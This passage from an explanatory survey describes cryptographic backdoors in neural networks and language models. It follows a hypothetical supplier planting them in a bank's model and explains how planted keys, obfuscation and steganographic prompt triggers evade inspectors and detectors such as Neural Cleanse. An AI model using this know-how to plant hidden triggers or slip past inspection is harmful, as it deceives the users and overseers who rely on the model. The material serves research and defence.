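The pancake pattern barely changes the variance of the weights. Similarly, rounding the heights of a million adults to the nearest centimetre sorts them into separate layers but hardly changes their average or variance. The layers in Snoogle's weights are also fine compared with the width of the bell curve. For k = 10, they are 0.16 standard deviations apart. Song and Tang say an algorithm could detect the layers by computing the covariance, which records the variance in every direction, but it would need about exp(γ²) samples. For γ = 2√10, that is on the order of 10¹⁷ samples,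 and each hidden unit provides only one.

An inspector who knew the secret direction s would see the gaps by plotting ⟨rᵢ, s⟩ for every unit. In almost every other direction, the plot is an ordinary bell curve. Trying directions one by one is infeasible in high dimensions because there are exponentially many noticeably different directions.

Before 2020, researchers could prove this only for restricted kinds of algorithm. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart showed in 2017 that no efficient "statistical query" algorithm, which uses only noisy averages over the whole distribution, can detect pancakes. Many practical methods belong to this class, but LLL doesn't, because it uses individual samples, and it succeeds when there are no errors. The link to lattice problems covers every efficient algorithm, so any efficient detector would also be a breakthrough in lattice cryptanalysis.

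### The ReLU version

Goldwasser and colleagues also backdoor a network of ReLU units, using a different pattern and assumption. In the honest network, each hidden unit computes ReLU(⟨rᵢ, x⟩) with standard normal weights rᵢ, and the model outputs yes if the units' average output exceeds a threshold τ. Training determines only τ.

This time the malicious trainer does add variance, along a secret unit vector ν with only k nonzero entries, where k is at most about √d. It draws the weight vectors rᵢ with variance 1 + θ along ν and 1 in every perpendicular direction. To activate the backdoor on an input x, the trainer adds λν to x for some number λ. The inner products ⟨rᵢ, x⟩ then spread out more widely. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero and keeps the positive ones, so its average output rises.

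For an input of length 1, the inner products have a standard deviation σ of about 1. The average of ReLU over a bell curve centred on zero is σ/√(2π), or about 0.40 here. If θ = 0.5, λ = 3 and x has almost no overlap with ν, adding λν raises the variance to about 1 + 9 × 1.5 = 14.5, so σ is 3.8 and the average rises to 1.52. If the threshold is between the two averages, this turns a no into a yes. Adding λν can't do the reverse.

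Detecting the extra variance is the problem of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). Ordinary PCA finds the directions in which data vary most. The sparse detection problem is to decide whether samples come from a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction or from one with extra variance along an unknown direction that has few nonzero entries.

A spectral method can miss variance that is really there because the network provides few samples. If there are as many hidden units as inputs, some direction in an honest network will have a measured variance of almost 4 by chance alone, so a true variance of 1.5 doesn't stand out. Examining only sparse directions would reduce the noise, but the number of ways to choose k positions out of d grows faster than any polynomial.

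Researchers' belief that sparse PCA is hard comes from its connection to the planted clique problem. In that problem, a coin toss for each pair of n points decides whether the pair is linked. Someone may then have chosen k of the points and linked all of them to each other. When k is well below √n, nobody knows an efficient way to tell whether this has happened, and Goldwasser and colleagues assume that none exists.

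Later summaries sometimes confuse the two constructions. Choudhary and colleagues, for instance, attribute both networks to sparse PCA. In the original paper, the Fourier network depends on the hardness of CLWE, and hence of lattice problems, while the ReLU network depends on the hardness of sparse PCA, and hence of finding planted cliques. An efficient algorithm for planted cliques would therefore remove the support for the claim that the ReLU backdoor is undetectable, without affecting the Fourier one.

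### A working version

The 2022 paper contained no code. In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the Fourier backdoor in Python in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, using only two standard numerical libraries. The finished model is an ordinary cosine network with unusual random numbers, and its code contains no branch and no test for a trigger.

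The main model had 64 inputs and 1,200 hidden units, with a key covering ten inputs. It was right 68.8% of the time on clean data, compared with 68.4% for a model without a backdoor. Adding the real key flipped 86.9% of decisions, while adding a random fake key flipped 48.9%.

According to the theorem, the real key should flip nearly 100% of decisions. Collins and colleagues traced the gap to the accuracy of the half-integers. Their software had used the loosest setting that met one of the paper's conditions, which gave a bound on the accumulated error of 3.46, far too large to guarantee a flip. After they tightened the setting, the real key flipped 99.8% or 99.9% of decisions, depending on how they drew the weights, while the fake key still flipped about half.

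They then tried to detect the backdoor with six statistical tests. Three examined the first-layer weights, checking whether the entries followed a normal distribution and whether any direction had excessive variance. The other three compared the outputs of backdoored and clean models. No test found a difference at the usual 5% significance level, either in the main model or in versions with up to 128 inputs and keys covering up to 40 of them.

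This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Most of the weight tests look at entries one at a time, whereas the pattern exists only in combinations of ten entries, so they would probably miss much cruder tampering too. Collins and colleagues tried to check the tests' power by running them on pairs of clean models, and again found no differences. But that comparison measures how often a test raises a false alarm. To measure power, they needed to run the tests on a backdoor that the tests should detect.

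They had also expected detection to become easier as the key covered a larger share of the inputs, and were reassured to see no such trend. The proof suggests that detection should instead become harder, since its guarantee gets stronger as the key covers more positions. Small keys are the concern, because a large computer could try all of the about 150 billion ways to choose ten positions out of 64.

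Collins and colleagues say that they did not test the hardness of CLWE and that the sizes they used have no cryptographic significance. They also didn't try a detector that adapts its queries to earlier answers. They showed that the mechanism works as the theory predicts and that anyone with ordinary programming skills could build it, but the claim that it is undetectable still rests entirely on the proof.

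### Does the key holder gain anything?

Bogdanov and colleagues say that an outsider can efficiently outdo the CLWE backdoor without the key, and that it scores below 1 on their measure of a backdoor's strength. They credit this objection to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn but don't give the argument.

This could happen if someone tries several random vectors. In the fake-key figures from 2026, a random vector flipped about half of all decisions. If attempts are independent, someone who tries ten on the same input has about a 99.9% chance that at least one will flip the decision.

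Vectors much shorter than the key in the main experiment, which had a length of 6.3, may do just as well. In an honest Fourier network, the correlation between an input's features before and after a change of length t is about e^(−2π²t²), which is below 1% at t = 0.5. The output layer then receives features almost uncorrelated with the original ones, and its decision is close to arbitrary unless the new input lies near a training example.

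The published objection concerns only the CLWE construction, but the ReLU network has a similar weakness because its average feature is proportional to the length of the input. In the example above, the key holder made a change of length 3 and raised the average from 0.40 to 1.52. Anyone can make a change of the same length by multiplying every entry of the input by 4, which raises the average to 1.60. The key holder's only advantage is that the key changes just k entries.

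If natural weaknesses are this easy to find, Snoogle doesn't need a backdoor. It has a copy of every model it sells, so it could train an honest one, search for changes that flip a customer's decision, and sell those. The key would still be useful because it works on the first attempt for every input with an adequate margin, and an accomplice can apply it without having a copy of the model or being able to query it.

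Goldwasser and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental evidence that networks with random hidden layers resist adversarial examples better than most. If that were true of a particular Fourier network, the key would give an attacker a bigger advantage. But nobody has shown it for the networks in the theorem, and the fake-key results suggest the opposite. The objection doesn't affect the proof of undetectability, but for the bank it means that a Fourier network could be just as easy to manipulate without a backdoor as with one.

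### Further training and leaked keys

If the bank retrains only the output layer on its own data, the backdoor stays, because the flip works for any output weights that leave an adequate margin. If it also trains the first layer, as engineers do with most modern networks, each ⟨rᵢ, s⟩ may drift away from its half-integer. A drift of 0.01 hardly matters, but after a drift of 0.25 the feature is no longer reliably related to its old value.

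Nobody has proved that either white-box backdoor survives this kind of training. Goldwasser and colleagues leave it as an open problem, and Collins and colleagues didn't test it. Running three copies of the network and taking a majority vote doesn't help Snoogle here, because an inspector would notice the copies.

A greater danger for Snoogle is that activation always adds the same vector, so anyone with an altered record and its original can recover the key. Both white-box backdoors are therefore replicable, unlike the signature backdoor. If the bank refuses an applicant who then returns with a doctored record, its files contain both versions, and it may be able to recover the key too. Collins and colleagues note that even without such a pair, repeated use of the same change could leave a pattern in the bank's logs.

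Once the bank has a Fourier key, it can also prove that the model wasn't honestly trained. It computes ⟨rᵢ, s⟩ for every hidden unit and checks how close the results are to half-integers. In an honestly trained network with 1,200 hidden units, the chance that all the results fall within 0.1 of a half-integer is about 10⁻⁸³⁹.

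## Can a backdoor hide from unlimited computing power?

An inspector with unlimited time could find either of the 2022 white-box backdoors by testing every direction in the first-layer weights. Bogdanov and colleagues presented a backdoor at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 that is statistically undetectable in the networks they study, so no amount of computation reliably reveals it. These networks can have many layers, unlike those in the 2022 white-box proofs.

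The model has the form M(x) = g(Ax). The first layer, A, is a table of m rows and n columns that turns n input numbers into m, with m much smaller than n. The honest supplier fills A with independent standard normal numbers and then freezes it. The function g represents the later layers, which training can adjust freely as long as they neither stretch nor shrink distances much. The inputs are lists of whole numbers from a fixed range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255. Snoogle follows the honest procedure except in how it draws the numbers in A.

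### Collisions instead of flipped decisions

The backdoor key is a vector z. Adding z to any input x barely changes the model's output M(x), although adding a random vector of the same size would change it a lot. Two different inputs x and x′ are δ-colliding if ‖M(x) − M(x′)‖ ≤ δ, so a smaller δ means a better collision.

A collision lets the key holder change the input without changing the output, so it can't turn a refusal into an approval. The backdoors in the previous sections did the reverse, flipping a decision with a small change to the input. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues call the two goals duals.

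This matters most for embedding models, which turn each input into a list of numbers so that similar inputs end up close together. Vaikuntanathan's talk *Cryptography and AI* illustrates the danger with NeuralHash, a system Apple announced in 2021 for matching photos on a phone against a database of known illegal images. If someone can give two similar pictures very different hashes, an illegal picture can go undetected, which the talk calls evasion. Collisions, in which different pictures have similar hashes, make it possible for an innocent picture to match the database, which the talk calls framing.

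A bank might use an embedding model to check whether a loan application resembles those of trusted customers. If Snoogle knows one trusted customer's record x, it can submit x + z, or x + 50z for a bigger change. This changes every field but leaves the embedding almost the same.

Snoogle can't use the key to choose what the second input looks like, so it can't make a photo of a boot collide with a particular photo of a handbag. Vaikuntanathan describes the result as collisions between "unrelated images", but in the proof z is a random pattern of +1s and −1s. Adding z to a photo shifts each pixel by one brightness level, which nobody would notice, and adding a large multiple of z produces what looks like heavy static.

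### Choosing the key before the weights

Suppose A has only one row, a list of n random numbers. The key assigns +1 or −1 to each number, which splits the list into two groups, and the key is good if the groups have nearly equal sums. A list of 100 random numbers has 2¹⁰⁰ possible splits, and the best typically leaves a difference of around 10⁻²⁹. Finding a split anywhere near that good is hard. The best efficient method known, which Narendra Karmarkar and Richard Karp published in 1982, repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference and usually ends up far from the best split.

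It is easy to work in the opposite order, choosing the split first and then making the list fit. For example, the key (1, −1, −1, 1) and the random row (1.2, −0.4, −0.7, 0.5) have an inner product of 2.8. Subtracting 0.7 times the key from the row gives (0.5, 0.3, 0, −0.2), whose inner product with the key is zero.

This changes a row of only four entries a lot. In a row of 10,000 entries, the inner product with a random key is typically about 100, so each weight has to move by only about 0.01, compared with the weights' standard deviation of 1. Bogdanov and colleagues use the same key to change every row of A this way. They make each inner product tiny and random instead of exactly zero, because an honestly generated matrix would never have a key that gives exactly zero for every row.

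The resulting matrix A maps z close to zero, so A(x + z) = Ax + Az is almost the same as Ax. The later layers don't stretch distances much, so the final outputs are almost the same too.

Snoogle can make Az only so small if the matrix is to pass for an honest one. Let N be the number of keys z that bring every entry of Az within κ√n of zero, so that a smaller κ means a better key. For an honest matrix and small κ, any particular z does this with probability about (0.8κ)ᵐ. There are 2ⁿ possible keys, so the average value of N is about 2ⁿ(0.8κ)ᵐ. This is large when κ is a little above 2^(−n/m) and close to zero when κ is much smaller. Snoogle can therefore plant a key with κ of about 2^(−n/m), but if it plants a far better one, the matrix will contain something that honest matrices lack.

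### Why the weights are not quite Gaussian

Snoogle's matrix looks like a Gaussian matrix that happens to have a good key. Nearly all honest matrices have good keys too, but the two distributions differ slightly because Snoogle chooses the key first, which favors matrices with more good keys. Similarly, if you ask random pupils how large their class is, the answers will average more than the true average class size, because large classes have more pupils to ask. If two matrices are equally likely under the Gaussian distribution, but one has three good keys and the other has one, Snoogle will produce the first three times as often.

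Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this is the only difference. The probability density of Snoogle's matrix A is the honest density multiplied by N(A)/E[N], where N(A) is the number of good keys for A and E[N] is its average over honest matrices. The total variation distance is therefore half the average of |N(A)/E[N] − 1|. If every matrix had the same number of keys, the distance would be zero.

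Some older cryptographic constructions can hide a backdoor from unlimited computing power because their algebra is so symmetrical that every instance has the same number of solutions. Neural networks work with real numbers, where the number of solutions varies. If two keys x and y overlap, Ax and Ay are correlated, so when x works for a matrix A, y is slightly more likely to work too.

To bound the variation, Bogdanov and colleagues compare E[N²] with E[N]². Let ρ be the overlap of two keys, meaning their inner product divided by n. The probability that both keys work for the same matrix is at most (1 − ρ²)^(−m/2) times what it would be if they were independent. Two random keys typically have an overlap of about 1/√n, so this factor is about 1 + m/(2n). Pairs with a large overlap are much more strongly correlated, but they are so rare that nearly all the variation comes from pairs that hardly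 overlap.

The average squared variation in N is therefore on the order of m/n, and the total variation distance is on the order of √(m/n), with an extra logarithmic factor in the general theorem. For m = 100 and n = 10,000, √(m/n) is 0.1, but the constants make the distance smaller. The factor above is 1.005, so N has a relative standard deviation of about 7%, and the distance is at most 0.036.

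### A test that nearly reaches the limit

An advantage of a few percent isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, because it shrinks only as fast as √(m/n). To reduce √(m/n) to one in a million, n would have to be a trillion times m.

An inspector can get this advantage without unlimited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues give a test that anyone can run in moments, which is to add up the squares of all the first-layer weights. In an honest matrix, each row varies freely in n directions, and each direction adds 1 to the expected total. Snoogle has removed almost all the variation in the direction of z, so each row adds about 1 less to the expected total.

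With m = 100 and n = 10,000, the honest total averages 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,414, while Snoogle's averages 999,900. An inspector who calls every model with a total below 999,950 backdoored has an advantage of about 0.028, which means guessing right 51.4% of the time when honest and backdoored models are equally common. No test, even one that counts every key, can do much better on a single model.

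The advantage adds up over many models, though. Suppose a regulator collects 1,000 models from Snoogle, each with its own first layer, and wants to know whether Snoogle plants keys in all of them or none. If Snoogle does plant keys, the combined total would be about 2.2 standard deviations too low, so the regulator could judge correctly about 87% of the time. This works only if the regulator knows exactly which distribution an honest supplier would use.

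### What the key is worth

An undetectable key is useless if outsiders can do as well without it. That was the objection to the 2022 Fourier backdoor, so Bogdanov and colleagues define a backdoor's strength by comparing the key holder with an efficient outsider who can read all the weights. Strength is the smallest output difference that such an outsider can achieve for any pair of inputs, divided by the largest difference that the key holder ever gets. If the strength is above 1, even the key holder's worst collision has a smaller output difference than the outsider's best.

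Outsiders can find some collisions. One simple method goes through the columns of A in order and gives each a plus or minus sign, whichever keeps the running total shorter. For m = 100 and n = 10,000, the best known efficient methods for keys of +1s and −1s reduce the entries of Az from about 100 to roughly 10, while a planted key reduces them to about 10⁻²⁸.

Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, give a reason to think that outsiders can't do much better. They show that any algorithm that finds much better keys can also be used to find short vectors in lattices, and the hardness of CLWE also rests on this problem. They start with an arbitrary lattice, generate many random points in space, and record where each lies within its cell of the lattice. With enough randomness, these positions are almost uniform whatever the lattice was, so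 they form the columns of a random matrix. A good key for this matrix is a way to add and subtract the random points so that the result is very close to a lattice point. That lattice point is closer to the origin than the vectors they started with.

The main theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues combines this hardness with the planted key. It says that Snoogle can modify any efficient training procedure for these networks so that the distance between honest and backdoored models is about √(m/n), and the strength is at least about

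2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here β is the distortion of the later layers, the ratio between the most and the least that they stretch any distance. For m = 100 and n = 10,000, the numerator is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Dividing by √(nm) = 1,000 leaves about 10²⁷, before the correction for β.

That correction can be large in a deep network. The guarantee weakens exponentially with depth, although *Backdoors in ML* (Vafa, 2026) lists "No hard depth constraint" among the theorem's features. The networks in the theorem use leaky ReLU units, which leave positive numbers alone and multiply negative ones by a small constant, commonly 0.01. With that constant, each layer can multiply the distortion by 100. Ten layers reduce the guaranteed strength from 10²⁷ to about 10⁷, even if the weight matrices themselves add no distortion, and fourteen layers reduce it below 1. With a constant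 of 0.5, the guaranteed strength would stay above 1 for about 90 layers.

Rounding also limits the backdoor's strength. The proof allows as many digits as the calculation needs, but ordinary software stores weights in 32 bits or fewer. Rounding 10,000 weights to 32 bits changes their inner product with z by about 2 × 10⁻⁶, far more than a planted value of 10⁻²⁸. The key would still beat the known methods by a factor of several million, though not by 2¹⁰⁰. Rounding doesn't make the backdoor easier to detect, because the honest model is rounded the same way.

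The proof must also show that if finding good collisions is hard in honest networks, it is hard in backdoored ones. The statistical distance between the two is only known to be within a few percent, which isn't small enough to guarantee this, because an outsider might find good collisions in a few percent of backdoored networks and in no honest ones. Bogdanov and colleagues rule out that possibility with a stricter measure of distance, the Rényi divergence, which depends on how much the ratio N(A)/E[N] varies. This implies that an outsider who succeeds on a share p of backdoored networks must succeed on a share of at least about p² of honest ones, so if the share of honest networks is negligible, the share of backdoored networks is too.

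The proof that the backdoored weights look like those of an honestly trained model needs no unproven assumption. Only the claim that people without the key can't do what its holder can depends on lattice problems being hard.

### Honest networks have keys too

The formula for the average value of N also gives the expected number of good keys in an honest matrix. In the running example, if a key counts as good when κ is at most twice 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that number is about 2 × 10²⁰. There are about 10³⁰¹⁰ vectors of +1s and −1s, so a random guess would practically never hit a good key. Nobody planted or knows any of these keys, but each would work as well as Snoogle's.

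An inspector with unlimited computing power could list every good key, but that would barely help. If the matrix is Snoogle's, each good key is equally likely to be the one Snoogle chose. The best possible test is to count the good keys and accuse the supplier if there are more than average. Because the count is usually within about 7% of the average, an inspector who started with a 50% probability that the model was backdoored would typically end up with one between 48% and 52%.

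So the weights provide almost no evidence of whether someone planted a backdoor in the model. A backdoored model differs from an honest one in that someone knows where a collision is. How strongly a failed inspection counts as evidence depends on this difference.

Bogdanov and colleagues point out that their result is interesting even without the backdoor, because an ordinary building block of machine learning contains a hard problem that nobody designed. Cryptographers usually have to design hard problems carefully, and small changes to the design often make the problems easy.

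### The key as proof

The key z is strong evidence of a backdoor, even though the weights reveal almost nothing. With two queries and no access to the weights, anyone who has z can check whether the model's outputs on z and on the all-zeros input are much closer than an efficient algorithm could have made them. If lattice problems are hard, nobody could have computed z from an honest matrix, so whoever generated the matrix must have generated z along with it.

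A bank could therefore prove that Snoogle planted a backdoor if the key leaked. As with the Fourier backdoor, a single pair of records, one from before activation and one from after, reveals the key.

Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that suppliers could use the same fact for a good purpose. A company that planted a key in its own model could later prove that the model is its own by revealing z. This works only once, since anyone who sees z can then make the same claim. The company could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic protocol that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. This would let it prove repeatedly that it knows a key without showing it.

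The key is incomplete evidence of ownership because it shows only who generated the first layer, which consists of random numbers that are not trained on the data. If another company took Snoogle's first layer and trained all the later layers itself, Snoogle's key would still pass the test, even though the other company had done nearly all the work. Customers may also dislike this form of proof, because a supplier that can prove ownership this way can also produce collisions whenever it wants.

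### Trying it on pictures of clothes

Bogdanov and colleagues tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. They trained an embedding model with a frozen first layer that turned 784 pixels into 256 numbers, and they penalised later layers that distorted distances. A simple classifier that used the embeddings was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the restrictions did not stop the network from learning.

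To make the change visible, they added a multiple of z to each picture, after compressing the pixel values towards grey to keep the result within the allowed range. The compression lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. In their illustration, an ankle boot covered in the key's pattern has an embedding much closer to the original boot's than another ordinary ankle boot does. They report that this distance can be orders of magnitude smaller than the distance between other pictures in the same category, depending on how much undetectability they give up.

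The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but the network is too small for the theorem to guarantee much. With m = 256 and n = 784, 2^(n/m) is only about 8, and dividing by √(nm) leaves a guaranteed strength far below 1. The sum-of-squares test would have an advantage of about 0.16, enough to guess right 58% of the time. In an honest matrix of this size, no key of +1s and −1s shrinks every entry of Az to much less than a seventh of its usual size. If the planted key does far better than that, an inspector with unlimited computing power could expose it by searching for such keys. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact statistical distance for this network to future work.

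The same trade-off affects their most striking results. In a separate experiment on single layers with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs, the planted key gave an Az of length between 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The best of three other algorithms reached only 0.03 to 0.13, which suggests a strength of around 10⁹. But honest matrices of that size would contain no key nearly as good, so the backdoors are no longer statistically undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this. They think it plausible that no *efficient* test could find the difference, but they haven't proved it.

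Planting too good a key can make it easier for an efficient inspector to find. The lattice algorithm LLL searches for unusually short vectors, and an extremely good key is one. In experiments with up to 50 inputs and 10/3 times as many inputs as outputs, LLL failed to find the key as long as κ was at least 10^(−m/3), where m is the number of outputs. With 50 inputs and 15 outputs, that threshold is 10⁻⁵.

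### Which networks the theorem covers

Each restriction on the network serves a specific purpose in the proof. Inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range because otherwise anyone could find perfect collisions. A matrix with more columns than rows always sends some nonzero vectors exactly to zero, and ordinary linear algebra finds them. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) explains why both conditions are needed to prevent this. If the inputs only had to be small, an outsider could scale such a vector down until it fit. If they only had to be whole numbers, the outsider could scale it up until rounding its entries hardly mattered. With both conditions, the entries have to stay small, so rounding them breaks the collision.

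Allowing each entry of the vector to be any whole number from −B to B still helps outsiders, improving their best collisions by a factor of roughly B. For ordinary images that factor is about 255, which is small compared with 2¹⁰⁰.

The first layer has to be random, frozen and much narrower than the input. Some networks do have random first layers, partly because a random projection approximately preserves the distances between points chosen in advance (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). But engineers normally train the first layer, which would disturb the planted key. Random changes of 0.001 to each of 10,000 weights would move the entries of Az by about 0.1. The hardness proof also needs far more inputs than first-layer outputs. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan leave open whether lattice problems imply the same hardness when the ratio of inputs to outputs is fixed, for example at three to one.

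The later layers must not shrink distances much, which excludes many common designs. An ordinary ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so it can merge inputs that the first layer kept apart. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs can also merge them. The Fashion-MNIST model therefore produced embeddings instead of choosing among the ten categories, which would have required a final layer with only ten outputs.

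In a network that breaks this last rule, Snoogle's key still works as long as the later layers don't stretch distances much, and the backdoor is just as hard to detect. But the proof that outsiders can't do as well no longer holds, because they might find collisions in the later layers without solving the hard problem in the first layer. For classifiers, flipping decisions is the more important problem. Vaikuntanathan lists as an open question whether anyone can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor that flips decisions and gives the key holder a real advantage over everyone else.

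## Do the proofs cover deep networks and language models in use?

No proof yet covers a language model or image classifier trained in the usual way and released unchanged. Bogdanov and colleagues' collision backdoor works in deep networks, but only if the first layer is random and frozen. Other researchers have come closer to covering the models people download, though they had to change either the model or the definition of "undetectable".

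### The missing honest distribution

The 2022 white-box proofs could use samples from a hard problem directly as weights, because the honest weights were independent normal numbers.

Nobody can describe the weights of a downloaded classifier so exactly. They may have begun as random numbers, but training adjusted them repeatedly, and each adjustment depended on the data and the other weights. The bank has one file of weights and no formula for the files it might have received instead. It could train many more models in the same way and compare them, but a bank that could afford this wouldn't need Snoogle. Even a thousand honest models wouldn't give a cryptographer the way to turn samples from a hard problem into weights that look exactly like trained ones, which the proof requires. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, call the mathematical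 description of trained weights an open problem.

### Scrambling the whole network

Kalavasis and colleagues, in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, avoid this problem by having the honest supplier train any network it likes and then scramble it before release. The proof compares two scrambled versions of the same trained network, so it doesn't depend on how the trained weights are distributed.

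The scrambling method is indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program without changing its output on any input. If two programs have the same size and behaviour, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them a rewritten version came from. For example, one program might test whether a number is divisible by 6 by dividing by 6, while another divides by 2 and then by 3. Once the two programs are padded to equal size and obfuscated, a reader can't tell which method each one uses.

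This doesn't hide a backdoor by itself, because a backdoored program behaves differently from an honest one on triggers. Kalavasis and colleagues solve this problem with a pseudorandom generator. This is an efficient function that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. Suppose Snoogle picks a secret 128-bit seed, stretches it to 256 bits and stores the result in the model. The model applies the generator to certain bits of each input and compares the output with the stored string. If they match, it returns the decision Snoogle wants.

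If Snoogle had stored 256 truly random bits instead, the chance that any seed produces the stored string would be at most 2⁻¹²⁸, because the generator has at most 2¹²⁸ outputs and there are 2²⁵⁶ strings of that length. The check would almost certainly never pass, so the model would behave exactly like the honest one, and obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. No efficient algorithm can tell the random string from the one Snoogle really stored, so the real backdoored model is also indistinguishable from the honest one.

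To hide the backdoor, Snoogle needs puzzles that are hard on average when it picks them at random, and pseudorandom generators provide those. Kalavasis and colleagues explain why it can't use just any hard puzzle, such as a logical formula that only Snoogle knows how to satisfy. For any one formula, some simple algorithm has the solution built in and can check for it.

The seed works for every input, so one customer could pass it on to others. To make the backdoor non-replicable, a backdoored classifier also requires a valid signature on the rest of the record, as in the 2022 black-box construction.

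Obfuscation works on circuits of logic gates, so the supplier has to convert the network into a circuit, obfuscate it, and convert it back into a network. The first conversion truncates each input number to k bits. If the network's output changes at most L times as fast as its input, truncation shifts the output by at most L/2ᵏ. For L = 1,000 and k = 32, that is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Snoogle puts the seed and signature in the least significant bits of the input, which changes each field of the loan record only slightly.

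The resulting theorem covers trained networks of any depth, as long as their output changes at a bounded rate. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

### Language models and the price of obfuscation

Text has no least significant digits in which to hide a seed. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume that there is a steganographic function, which can hide a string of bits in a prompt and recover it later. They illustrate this with typos, where the standard spelling of a word stands for 0 and a common misspelling stands for 1. A 128-bit seed would then need 128 suitable words, about 64 of them misspelt, which would look suspicious. The formal definition of the function requires only that the bits be recoverable, so the prompt need not keep its meaning.

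The delivered program contains two complete language models, one honest and one malicious, and the hidden seed determines which one answers. With the extra assumption, this backdoor is also white-box undetectable. It has no signature check, though, so Kalavasis and colleagues don't claim it is non-replicable.

Nobody can yet use obfuscation-based backdoors on a real model. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues say that indistinguishability obfuscation remains far from practical. Honest suppliers' models would also have to contain obfuscated circuits. Because the definition of indistinguishability obfuscation covers only programs of equal size, an honest supplier would have to pad its circuit to match the backdoored one, which for a language model means adding enough idle gates to hold a second language model.

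Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have good reasons to obfuscate their networks, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. They compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code. But a bank that received an obfuscated network would know it was unreadable and could insist on the original. The theorem is a good reason to refuse obfuscated weights, but it doesn't show that anyone could hide a backdoor equally well in the readable weights that people download now.

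In 2024, Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions directly into a language model's weights so that no efficient attacker could find a working trigger, even with full access to the weights. But Eggen and colleagues note that this backdoor is not fully white-box undetectable.

### Hiding a sparse secret under noise

Choudhary and colleagues start with a trained image classifier and modify it without scrambling it. They change only its last few layers, which are fully connected. They add a faint pattern to some of the weights in those layers, along a secret direction with few nonzero entries, and cover it with random noise. The reference model gets only the noise.

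This makes the unknown distribution of trained weights irrelevant. An inspector who has the original weights can subtract them, which leaves either plain normal noise or noise with slightly more variance along a secret sparse direction. Telling these apart is the sparse PCA problem, which the 2022 ReLU backdoor also relies on. The proof covers several layers by replacing them one at a time. Each replacement gives the inspector a small added advantage, so the total stays small if the number of layers is fixed.

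The guarantee is weaker than white-box undetectability in the 2022 sense, because the planted clique assumption ensures only that the inspector's advantage tends to zero, not that it is negligible. Eggen and colleagues point out that the same is true of the 2022 ReLU backdoor.

The theorem also compares backdoored models only with the noisy reference, and Eggen and colleagues object that such noisy weights don't occur naturally. The defence of this reference was that it assigns the same labels as the original model. In experiments with nine combinations of network and image collection, the two agreed on between 97.17% and 99.97% of test images. The proof that they agree also assumes that the original model decides confidently on nearly all ordinary inputs, an assumption that doesn't cover altered inputs. In the experiments, however, the rate at which triggers worked differed between the noisy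 and original models by less than one percentage point on average in every combination.

The accuracy figures are a bigger problem. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the original and noisy versions of ResNet-18, a widely used image network, both averaged 94.3% accuracy, while the backdoored versions averaged 85.2%. The noisy models' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, so an inspector who knew what to expect could catch most of the backdoored ones with an ordinary held-out test. The theorem allows the inspector to know the data and the original weights, so this test counts as a distinguisher. It doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns the limit of very wide layers, but the theorem's guarantee can't apply to these networks.

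A bank with only one model might attribute its 85% accuracy to mediocre training. The backdoor also did much less damage to vision transformers (image classifiers built like language models), which lost at most 1.4 percentage points of accuracy.

Choudhary and colleagues also tried three existing detectors that work by reconstructing possible triggers. With their results pooled, Neural Cleanse flagged 33% of backdoored models and 34% of noisy reference models, FeatureRE flagged 32% and 31%, and UNICORN flagged 31% and 17%. Only UNICORN may have detected a real difference. This is weak evidence of stealth, because a detector that flags a third of clean models isn't working well, so the case for undetectability has to rest on the proof.

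The triggers worked 93% to 99.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 61% to 96% on the other two datasets. Further training on a few hundred clean images cut the success rate from 80% to 3% for ResNet-18 on SVHN, but left it above 99% for the vision transformer on CIFAR-10.

### Using directions the network already has

Eggen and colleagues do without an artificial reference, but they also have no proof. A classifier that can tell ships from trucks must represent them differently in its internal layers, so some direction in those layers leads from "ship" towards "truck". They find such a direction and strengthen the network's response to it. Then they look for a small change to the image that moves its internal representation in that direction. The finished model has the same architecture as the original and differs only in the weights of its output layer.

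They conjecture that, with suitable settings, no practical test can reliably tell these weights from clean ones. They argue that trained networks already contain strong, irregular patterns, so a detector would often mistake a learned feature for a planted one. Unlike the cryptographic proofs, the conjecture isn't derived from a known hard problem.

Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that the direction is not very secret, because an inspector can estimate it from the model. A classifier with ten categories has only 45 pairs of categories to check. The hard part is knowing how strong each direction would be in a clean model. An inspector could measure this by training some clean models, but Eggen and colleagues assume that the customer lacks the data, expertise or computing power to do so.

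The experiments covered 16 combinations of network, image dataset and pair of categories. The triggers worked 85% to 100% of the time, and Neural Cleanse detected none of the backdoors. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to nine percentage points, though it barely changed for most of the vision transformers.

The same triggers also worked on the clean models, in 0% to 96% of cases, so the backdoor's added effect varied widely. In one vision transformer, the backdoor raised the rate at which cars were classified as trucks only from 91% to 95%. In another, it raised the rate at which one type of blood cell was classified as another from 0% to 89%.

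### Finding ordinary backdoors in language models

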